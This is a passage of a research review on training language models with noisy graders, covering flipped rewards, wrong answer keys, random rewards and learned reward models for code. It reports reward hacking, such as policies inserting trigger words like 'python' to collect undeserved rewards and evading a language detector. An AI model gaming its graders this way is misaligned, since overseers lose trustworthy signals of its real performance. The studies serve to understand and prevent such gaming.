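A year earlier, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) had found a similar tolerance in mathematics, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 problems and, for a random share of the questions, flipped the reward of every output. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% when 40% of questions had flipped rewards. Training failed when 50% of questions had flipped rewards.

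Another experiment in the same paper shows that little of the climb from 5% to 72% required rewarding correct answers. Lv and colleagues replaced the answer check with a count of 40 phrases, such as "we know that", which they had picked from the outputs of the model trained on correct rewards. Each phrase earned 0.025, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept revisiting finished solutions until it ran out of space for the final answer. Checking answers gave a peak only 5.6 points higher than counting phrases did, and flipping 40% of the answer-check rewards lowered that peak by 3.8 points.

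Lv and colleagues conclude that outputs with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does limited harm. They limit this conclusion to models that already reason well. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated reward errors poorly. Gupta and Joshi note that it collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning.

They also argue that flipping individual outputs only slows training and is too mild to be worth studying. The runs by Plesner and colleagues are evidence against this, at least for GRPO with a fixed budget.

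Lv and colleagues varied the accuracy of a reward model for open-ended questions, which have no answer key, and used GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies on 200 prompts. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat the one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with a 65% accurate model by 25%. The least accurate model's scores also had the lowest variance, 0.067 compared with 0.194 for the most accurate model. Razin and colleagues showed that low variance alone slows training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

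### Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes

Unlike random flips, which favor no particular answer, a faulty answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this case using wrong answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B as labels.

Zhu and Kang took the incorrect labels used in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) and first checked whether they were really wrong. In a sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers, compared them with the labels, and inspected samples by hand. They removed the 16.4% of the data whose labels were correct or doubtful, which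 left 12,769 problems.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the remaining wrong labels. On MATH-500, it finished 9.0 points below a copy trained on correct labels. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two families of competition problems. The average gap grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 when all of them were. Training ran for three passes through the data, after which they saw no further improvement, so the wrong labels lowered the level the policy reached and didn't just slow its learning.

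In a control run, rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required box worked at least as well as training it on wrong labels. When given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

Applying the J analysis to each question separately can explain this. On a mislabelled question, the grader rejects every correct output and accepts wrong outputs that match the label, so J is negative. When half the labels are wrong, J can still be positive on average, even though training makes the model worse on the mislabelled half. The wrong labels in this experiment were also answers the model was already inclined to give. Its average reward was 149% higher on them than on correct labels, so training had many chances to reinforce the model's mistakes.

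This difference explains much of the disagreement between Zhu and Kang and the more optimistic studies. Neither Lv and colleagues nor Plesner and colleagues repeatedly pushed the policy towards the same wrong answer. In the 150 steps that Lv and colleagues report, training covered at most about 19,200 of their 57,000 problems, so an error on one question could not repeat. Plesner and colleagues' errors changed on every pass.

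Changing the algorithm did not help when half the labels were wrong. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO, including one that corrects for label errors, which they gave the true error rate. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels.

The paper also describes an experiment that removed natural errors instead of adding artificial ones. The researchers found and corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is perhaps the most persuasive part of the paper, since human annotators had made the errors.

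### Trigger words

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues added simple faults to a correct checker. The faults depended on the model's output, which a policy can change, unlike an answer key. The task was adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, so the right answer was never in doubt. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, and tested them on 500 new problems.

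| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common maths formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

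False negatives did little harm here because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words so that the language detector did not classify its answers as English. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

False positives did more harm because the policy could learn to produce them. Once every output contains the trigger word, every reward is 1 and learning stops. What the policy has learned by then depends on the word. With "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, so accuracy stopped rising at a mediocre level. With "python", it also learned to answer with something that looked like a program followed by an invented result, which was useless for the task.

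Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They compute every output's advantage from the true reward, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. In the group of four with one correct program, the advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. A trigger phrase that appears in the correct program and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while one that appears only in wrong programs has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

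They trained OLMo3-7B once with each of 51 three-token phrases as the trigger, all of which appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs before training. These four show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
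| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |

Rewarding a phrase that accompanies wrong answers leads to collapse if the phrase is common. If it is rare, it tends to disappear, because training also rewards correct outputs, which seldom contain it. A rewarded phrase that accompanies correct answers spreads along with them even if it starts out rare, and the policy then stops improving.

Gupta and Joshi condense this into a rule that the loss follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. The rule explains why a harmful trigger can be safe when it is rare enough. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect. But the rule does not work as a literal formula. The product is about −0.008 for "Let me verify" and 0.011 for "add the first", yet "Let me verify" did less damage. Treating conditional advantage and initial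 frequency separately, as Egashira and colleagues do, is safer.

The damage also depends on how often the trigger produces the undeserved reward. When "python" did so only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word at all, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct checker. A simple explanation is that, at 50%, a wrong output with the word receives 0.5 on average, while a correct output always receives 1. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a conditional advantage that is too low, but that cannot be right, because conditional advantage depends on the true reward and not on how often the fault occurs.

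A grader's error rate before training does little to predict these problems. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted by allowing near misses on only one side of the right answer. The result was worse than with the full range, probably because the policy learned to guess consistently too high or too low. The main pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses held across three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter model. The faults are artificial, and real graders may have several at once.

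### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, even though J is zero for such rewards and training on them should have no systematic effect. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, the unfiltered wrong labels by 24.1, and a reward for formatting alone by 13.8. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

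*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping. Suppose the limit on a change in a token's probability is 20% of its current value in either direction. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20% without passing 100%, so the limit never blocks an increase, but it does block decreases below 72%. Random changes therefore tend to make likely tokens likelier, which strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math has a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps on MATH-500. In Egashira and colleagues' models, a similar habit ruined the arithmetic.

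Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also describes training on freshly generated calculations that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave marginal and unstable ones, and inverted rewards caused a rapid collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

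The third candidate explanation is the general strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. Gupta and Joshi summarise the paper as finding that the clipping bias is too small for a model to learn anything from it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which counts against any explanation based on Qwen's peculiarities.

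Random rewards can also improve models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 on prompts that contained a standard instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem, and rewarded the outputs at random. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Keeping or removing the instruction strongly affected the outcome, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training can evidently bring out an ability the model already has, even without a real question or an informative reward. This does not rule out memorisation as another cause of the gains on MATH-500.

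The dispute is unresolved, partly because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Random rewards do not reliably help even with Qwen, since training failed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for half of all questions.

### The controls a comparison needs

Whatever the explanation, the random-reward result means that the most natural measure of a substitute reward, its gain as a share of the gain from correct rewards, can make it look better than it is. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels gave a gain of 24.1 points, 83% of the 29.1 points from correct rewards, but random rewards gave 21.4. Compared with random rewards, correct rewards added 7.7 points and the wrong labels added 2.7, some of which may be due to "wrong" labels that were in fact right.

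A comparison between a score and a verifiable reward needs at least two more training runs on the same model and prompts, one with random rewards and one that rewards only the format. If training on the score does no better than these runs, the policy has learned nothing from how the score measures quality. Gupta and Joshi also recommend using more than one model family, testing on problems published after the model's training data ends, and checking for memorised test problems.

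The untrained model should also be tested fairly. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised figures and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, since adding examples requires no training.

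### Structure and rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies published up to September 2026 that the structure of grading errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Systematic errors that it cannot trigger, such as wrong labels, reduce accuracy gradually or do limited damage.

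The experiments above fit this account, but they also show that the error rate still matters. Flipping 40% of groups did far more harm than flipping 20%, the damage from wrong labels grew steadily as their share increased, and the "python" fault became harmless when it occurred half as often.

Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central results rest on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Qwen2.5-Math may have memorised problems from MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which puts all its results on those tests in doubt. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification for agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Because the studies differ in models, training budgets and reference standards,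 the survey compares only the direction of effects, not their size. It therefore can't be used to estimate how much more the structure of errors matters than their rate.

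## Replacing unit tests with scores in code generation

A real reward model's errors are messier than the ones researchers inject, so the most direct evidence comes from training with scores instead of unit tests and comparing the resulting policies on held-out problems. Four groups did this for code in 2025 and 2026, and each found a score that did about as well as the tests or better. But three of those scores came from models that had learned from trusted tests, and the fourth result is weaker than it looks.

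### How CodeScaler learned to grade programs

CodeScaler is a reward model that reads a problem and a program and returns a score without running the program. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *CodeScaler*) built it from an ordinary training run that used unit tests as the reward. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO for 250 steps on DeepCoder, a collection of about 24,000 programming problems with verified tests, sampling eight programs per problem and keeping the programs and their test results. They discarded the programs from the first 100 steps, then paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one test for the same problem, which gave 52,574 pairs.

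Pairs collected this way contain the mistakes that a policy makes as it improves, but not every mistake it could learn to make. For example, a policy might earn a high score with a tidy program that solves a different problem. Zhu and colleagues therefore added, at a rate of about 30%, pairs in which the losing program came from a different problem. On a test set that included such mismatches, the reward model's AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.990.

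They did not train the reward model from scratch. They started from SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters, and continued training it with the usual formula for preference pairs, which researchers call the Bradley-Terry model. For a correct program with score r⁺ and a wrong one with score r⁻, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

The loss is 0.13 when the correct program scores 2 points higher than the incorrect one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training to reduce the loss raises the correct program's score relative to the incorrect one's.

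Reinforcement learning on the scores needed two more pieces. When a developer runs tests, a program with a syntax error simply fails, but a reward model may give it a high score because it looks plausible. Zhu and colleagues added a filter that accepts an output only if it contains a single block of code and a parser can read that code. They also reshaped the score. The raw score z can be negative, so a reward of zero for broken code could beat the reward for a working program. The reshaped reward is

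$$R = \begin{cases} \ln(1 + e^{z}) & \text{if the code is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The logarithm is always positive, so broken code always ranks last. It leaves high scores almost unchanged and compresses low ones. A raw score of 10 stays at 10, while −3 becomes 0.05 and −6 becomes 0.002. Improving a very bad program to a bad one therefore adds little to the policy's reward.

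### CodeScaler against the tests

Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on the DeepCoder problems with four different rewards: the tests, CodeScaler, the original SkyworkRM, and AceCodeRM. AceCodeRM is a 7-billion-parameter reward model for code whose developers counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. The table gives the average percentage of correct programs on four benchmarks (LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and CodeForces), with eight attempts at each problem.

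| Reward in training | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Unit tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| SkyworkRM | 29.33 | 35.08 |

The 8B policy's advantage of 1.55 points is weak evidence, because the paper reports no repeated runs, and Plesner and colleagues found that the peak scores of identical runs varied with a standard deviation of about one point on a different set of problems. The 14B policy's advantage of 4.23 points is harder to attribute to chance, but something seems to have gone wrong in the run with tests. On MBPP, the 14B policy trained on tests solved 75.45%, slightly less than the 8B policy trained on tests, while the 14B policy trained on AceCodeRM solved 81.22%. MBPP accounts for about 1.5 of the 4.23 points.

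Unlike the other reward, CodeScaler had already been trained on labelled solutions to the same DeepCoder problems, so its scores could partly reflect which approaches had worked for each problem in that data. Its reported AUC of 0.879 was also measured on records of training on these problems, and may be lower on new problems.

The comparison on two other collections, KodCode and rStarCoder, avoids this difficulty because CodeScaler had not been trained on either. It still beat the tests, by 1.72 and 0.64 points with the 8B policy and by 1.71 and 2.18 with the 14B policy. Language models wrote the tests in both collections, and some are poor. One rStarCoder problem is to count the ways to arrange a flowerbed for inputs up to 30, but its tests stop at 9, so a program far too slow for larger inputs passes them all. CodeScaler's advantage was larger here than on DeepCoder's verified tests only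 for the 8B policy on KodCode, and trivially so, which suggests that faulty tests were not the main reason for its success.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to the density of the score, which gives an update even when every program in a group fails. Density can't fully explain the gains, because SkyworkRM and AceCodeRM give equally dense scores and trained worse policies than the tests did. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested density more directly by replacing a pass/fail reward with a denser one, the share of tests passed. The final policies did not reliably improve, because the updates did not consistently favour programs that pass every test.

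CodeScaler's advantage may instead come from knowledge gained outside the problem being scored. Each problem's tests provide information only about that problem, but the reward model was trained on comparisons among tens of thousands of programs, starting from a model trained on general preferences. No experiment has isolated this effect.

### More problems and longer runs

Because CodeScaler can grade problems that have no tests, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 20,000 new problems, added them to DeepCoder's 24,000, and trained the 8B model on both sets. It reached an average score of 39.60, which they report as a gain of 14.64 points over the untrained model. But training with CodeScaler on the DeepCoder problems alone had already raised the average to 38.56, so the new problems added about one point.

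The other reward models did badly on the same mixture. Training on SkyworkRM collapsed. The policy's outputs grew extremely long while its scores fell rapidly, so this was a breakdown of training rather than over-optimisation. The best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 30.98. Training on AceCodeRM did not collapse, but the policy got steadily worse and averaged 32.43.

CodeScaler sometimes gives a wrong program the highest score in its group, a weakness that a policy could in principle exploit. Zhu and colleagues found that these wrong programs were 28% longer than correct programs with the highest score. In one example, the task is to count the swaps that move all black balls to the right and all white balls to the left. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a program of 661 characters that moved the balls the wrong way scored 7.53.

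To see whether the policy would learn to exploit such errors, the researchers extended the 8B run on DeepCoder from 250 to 650 steps, which covers each problem three or four times. The score and the share of correct programs both kept rising. This is reassuring for runs of that length, but developers may train for much longer.

The paper also reports that CodeScaler is about ten times as fast as unit tests. That figure comes from choosing the best of eight finished programs, where the unit-test method had to write its own tests first. For 467 problems, writing the tests took 979 seconds, running them took 517, and scoring with CodeScaler took 146. A developer who already has tests would save only 371 seconds by using CodeScaler, and generating the programs would take the same time either way.

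CodeScaler still needs tests, but at an earlier stage. Someone must first collect problems with good tests and complete a training run on them. This work is worthwhile if the resulting reward model can then grade code from other policies and for other problems, as it did for the 14B policy and the two collections it was not trained on.

### Two reward models that looked equally good

Fixing a bug in a real software project takes an agent dozens of turns, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. The usual verifiable reward comes from fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to replace or supplement these tests. Each model reads the record of an entire attempt, including the final code changes, and answers YES or NO to whether the agent resolved the issue. The score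 is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

Developers often judge a reward model by having it pick the best of many attempts. Shum and colleagues had an agent attempt each task 32 times and measured how often the highest-scoring attempt was correct. Two early reward models, A and B, raised the agent's success rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. But a policy trained on A's scores improved smoothly, while training on B's scores became unstable and collapsed.

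Reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, while picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest. In a sample of eight tasks, B often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones. Its AUC was 0.095 lower than A's, and its expected calibration error was about three times as high.

CodeScaler's results contain a similar mismatch. A version with 1.7 billion parameters was worse than SkyworkRM at picking the best of eight programs (an average of 38.16 against 41.17), but the 8B policy trained with its scores averaged 35.40, compared with 29.33 for the policy trained with SkyworkRM's. Part of that difference comes from the syntax filter and the reshaped reward, which raised the SkyworkRM policy's average to about 32.0 when both were added.

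Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both a high AUC and good calibration. The case for AUC fits the theory, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of calibration, because reward models A and B differed in AUC, calibration and training data. Each was trained on 20,000 attempts. A's came from several agents working on several collections of tasks, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from one outside model working on one collection, with four failures for every success.

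Their mathematical argument for calibration also fails. They reason that a calibrated score gives the same expected update as the true labels, but a perfectly calibrated score can still be identical for every attempt at a task, and then the policy learns nothing. They also trained with GSPO, which computes advantages as GRPO does and so ignores the absolute level of the scores. Poor calibration may still be a useful warning that a reward model ranks attempts badly. A reward model trained on only 500 attempts had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000, and a model that has learned so little is likely to rank badly too.

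### SWE-RM with and without tests

The final reward model, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 attempts labelled by fail-to-pass tests. It has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time, and accepts up to 256,000 tokens. This context length matters because only 12.5% of the attempts fit into 32,000 tokens, the limit of several earlier models.

Shum and colleagues used it to train a policy of the same size, which had first learned from examples of agents at work. Their best reward adds SWE-RM's score s, between 0 and 1, to the result of the tests:

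| Outcome of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tests pass | 1 + s |
| Tests fail | s |
| Agent does not finish | s − 0.5 |

When the reward combines the test result with the score, an attempt that fails the tests can never get a higher reward than one that passes. Suppose a group contains one successful attempt with a score of 0.9 and three failures with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. With the score alone, the success and the highest-scoring failure both get an advantage of 1. With the combined reward, the success gets 1.55 and the failure 0.20, so the update still reinforces the failure, but much less. When all attempts fail, their test results are identical, so the score alone determines which attempts the update reinforces.

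On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the policy trained on tests alone resolved 51.8% and the policy trained on tests and the score together resolved 54.8%, a difference of 15 issues with one attempt at each. The policy trained on the score alone improved faster at first than the one trained on tests but made weaker progress later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the score. The three-point gain therefore supports adding a score to tests rather than replacing tests with a score.

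They also evaluated the policies on four other benchmarks.

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and score | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Score alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated score | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Here the score alone was within half a point of the tests alone on three benchmarks and slightly better on Terminal Bench. Combining the two did best on every benchmark. The last row is weaker evidence for the importance of calibration than it appears, because its reward model differs from SWE-RM in almost every respect. It learned from only 5,000 attempts, all by one outside model on a single collection of tasks, and its AUC was also lower.

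### Static checks and other cheap rewards

CodeScaler and SWE-RM both need a large model to compute the reward. Ouyang and colleagues asked whether something much simpler would do. They trained two ordinary models and two diffusion models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 1,438 hard problems from a public collection, using each of five rewards:

- **Format:** 1 if a program can extract code from the output, and 0 otherwise.
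- **Syntax:** 1 if a parser can read the code, and 0 otherwise.
- **Similarity:** how closely the code's tokens and structure match a reference solution.
- **Static check:** the score out of 10 from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely errors and poor style, divided by 10.
- **Execution:** the share of unit tests that the program passes.

The paper concludes that the static check is a strong alternative to execution, and that it works better than execution on three of the four models. This is surprising because Pylint checks code without considering the problem it is meant to solve. A program that prints 0 and has a proper description at the top can get full marks on any task.

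HumanEval has 164 problems and the version of MBPP used here has 378, so readers can easily convert the reported scores into numbers of problems. MBPP+ grades the same programs as MBPP but uses additional tests. Each cell gives the results for the untrained model, static checks and execution, in that order.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 145 / 140 / 150 | 312 / 326 / 322 | 268 / 264 / 272 |
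| Seed-Coder | 139 / 140 / 139 | 322 / 328 / 326 | 269 / 268 / 268 |
| DiffuCoder (diffusion) | 107 / 111 / 97 | 265 / 274 / 272 | 223 / 230 / 237 |
| Dream-Coder (diffusion) | 115 / 121 / 112 | 289 / 297 / 295 | 248 / 252 / 253 |

Seed-Coder solved one more problem on HumanEval and two more on MBPP when trained with the static check than with execution. With one training run per reward, these differences are too small to be meaningful. On LiveCodeBench, Seed-Coder did best with the format reward, which carries no information about correctness, scoring 34.1% compared with 33.6% for execution.

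The static check's larger leads over execution come from the diffusion models on HumanEval, largely because training on execution left both models worse than before. The token limit may have contributed, since the diffusion models could write at most 256 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others, and a longer program would have been cut off before it could pass a test.

The static check compared least favorably with execution on MBPP+. It beat execution by two to four problems on MBPP for every model, but with the additional tests in MBPP+ it tied on one model and fell behind by one to eight problems on the others. Policies trained on static checks seem to have written more programs that pass a limited set of tests but fail a thorough one.

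The results also depend on the training problems. When Ouyang and colleagues trained DiffuCoder with static checks, using hard problems raised its LiveCodeBench score from 13.4% to 15.5%, but using easy and medium ones lowered it to 11.5% and 12.2%. Static checks left a model below its untrained score in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and running unit tests did so in 7. Because unit tests so often made the model worse, this set-up is a poor one for finding a replacement for them.

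The remaining rewards were even less promising. The syntax reward lowered all five of DiffuCoder's scores, and the similarity reward nearly halved its LiveCodeBench score, to 7.1%. Adding rewards together did not help either, as the sum of the format and execution rewards lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 65.2% to 47.6%. When the rewards were introduced one at a time, each only after the policy had done well on the previous one, the model scored 64.6%, still just below its score before this training.

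### Tests written by a model

A developer can also still run the code but have a model write the tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the ReasonFlux-Coder models to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the researchers run every program on every test. A program earns its reward by passing trusted tests that come with the problem. A new test earns a positive reward if every correct program passes it, and the reward grows with the number of wrong programs it catches. If any correct program fails the test, the test receives a penalty that grows with the number of wrong programs that pass it.

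The reward for tests follows from a simple model of their errors. Let p be the probability that a generated test is correct, a the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the probability that it passes a faulty one. The model assumes that correct programs pass all correct tests and fail all faulty ones. Wang and colleagues show that, with enough tests, correct programs almost always pass more of them than wrong programs do if and only if

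$$\mu = p(1-a) - (1-p)\,b > 0$$

If a fraction p of the tests are correct, a correct program passes a random test with probability p. A wrong program passes with probability pa + (1 − p)b, where a and b are its chances of passing a correct test and an incorrect one. The difference between the two pass probabilities is μ, which is the same quantity as J. With p at 80% and the error rates measured for one of the paper's models (a = 0.365 and b = 0.091), μ is about 0.49. Because μ is positive, adding tests makes the reward more reliable, provided that the tests' errors are independent. If the model misreads the problem, all its tests may share the same mistake, and adding more won't help.

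Wang and colleagues used tests written by the 4-billion-parameter ReasonFlux-Coder as a reward for training another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the Qwen model had improved about as much as a copy trained on trusted tests.

The result is encouraging, but the smaller model was a much better programmer than the 14B model it helped to train. It solved 74.9% of LiveCodeBench problems, while the 14B model started at 33.5%. It had also been trained to write tests with the help of trusted ones, which raised the share of its LiveCodeBench tests that were correct from 50.9% to 86.8%. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether a model could write adequate tests for a policy as strong as itself.

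### What makes a good code verifier

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) studied how best to train a model that grades code without running it. Each verifier sees two to five programs for the same problem and must identify the only correct one. The full training method uses GRPO and lets the verifier reason at length before answering. The researchers removed one component of this method at a time, at three model sizes.

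With the full recipe, verifiers of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters chose correctly 44%, 65% and 81% of the time, averaged over four test sets. Random guessing would give 32%. Removing long reasoning hurt the largest model most, lowering its accuracy to 54%. Replacing training on the verifier's own fresh outputs with DPO on a fixed set of examples hurt the smallest model most. Accuracy fell by 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters but by fewer than 7 at 14 billion, where each training step also used about a fifth as much compute. Learning from wrong answers as well as right ones added roughly 13 points at every size.

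The best verifier was right 88% of the time on the standard test set, where every wrong program passes less than half of its tests, but only 67% of the time on a harder set, where wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of their tests. A policy is likely to produce more of these near misses as it improves, so verification may become harder during training. Altering the programs to mislead the verifier reduced accuracy less, at least for the largest model, which still chose correctly 84% of the time.

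Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not train any policies on their verifiers' scores, because they considered this too expensive and too noisy. They instead measured how well a verifier ranks all the programs in a list, as a stand-in for its value in reinforcement learning. To check this measure, they had the verifiers choose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Random choice solved 15.6%, the best verifier 24.8%, and running the tests 26.2%. The ranking measure correctly predicted which of two verifiers would choose better in all 37 pairs with a statistically clear difference. But SWE-RM's models A and B were equally good at choosing, and only one of them could train a policy. The advice from Venkatkrishna and colleagues is therefore well supported for picking the best of several programs but remains a conjecture for reinforcement learning.

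Long reasoning also makes verifiers slower, which weakens one of the usual arguments for replacing tests. The best of these verifiers may generate up to 16,000 tokens before judging a program, and in many cases running the program would be quicker. CodeScaler instead computes a score in a single pass over the program.

### What the successful scores had in common

The scores that clearly compared well with unit tests as rewards came from models trained on the outcomes of running code. A policy trained with CodeScaler's scores averaged 9.2 points more than one trained with scores from the original SkyworkRM. An estimated 6.6 points of that gap came from further training the reward model on test-labelled pairs, and about 2.7 came from the syntax filter and reshaped reward.

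The quality of those earlier tests also mattered. Zhu and colleagues built a second version of CodeScaler from a run on KodCode, whose tests were written by a model. They used both versions to train the 8B model on rStarCoder problems.

| Reward on rStarCoder problems | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler, from DeepCoder's tests | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |
| CodeScaler, from KodCode's tests | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
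| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |

When it relied on the weaker tests, the reward model did worse than direct testing on two of the three benchmarks. Loosening the definition of a correct program to include any that passed more than 70% of its tests had a smaller effect, lowering the policy's average on DeepCoder from 38.56 to 37.94.

The reward models also learned from outputs like those they would grade. CodeScaler's pairs came from a policy in the middle of training. Shum and colleagues found that a mixture of attempts by the agent under evaluation and by an outside model gave a higher AUC than either source alone. For one agent, the AUC was 0.804 with the mixture, compared with 0.785 and 0.778 with the single sources.

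Larger reward models produced better policies. The 8B policy averaged 35.40 with a 1.7B CodeScaler, 37.20 with a 4B one and 38.56 with an 8B one, compared with 37.01 with unit tests. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when judges predicted test results on MBPP. But the reward model need not be larger than the policy, since the 8B CodeScaler also worked for the 14B policy.

Each successful set-up kept some fixed check outside the learned score. CodeScaler's filter gave unreadable code the lowest reward, SWE-RM's best results relied on tests during training, and ReasonFlux-Coder's tests still had to run. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* describes another method of this kind, Posterior-GRPO, which adds a model's score for the reasoning only when the program passes its tests. CodeScaler is the main evidence that developers can sometimes do without tests at this stage.

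All of these successes came from areas where good tests already existed. The reward models could learn from those tests and then grade similar problems without tests, at least for a few hundred training steps. None of the experiments started from a kind of programming task that had no reliable way to tell correct programs from wrong ones.

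## Judges against answer checkers in mathematics and science

In mathematics and much of science, the verifiable reward usually comes from an answer key. A checker extracts the final answer from the policy's output, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. A judge can make the same comparison by reading both answers, or it can assess the whole solution without a reference. Checkers and judges tend to err in opposite directions. The direction matters because a policy can learn to exploit errors that give it undeserved rewards.

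### Why checkers reject and judges accept

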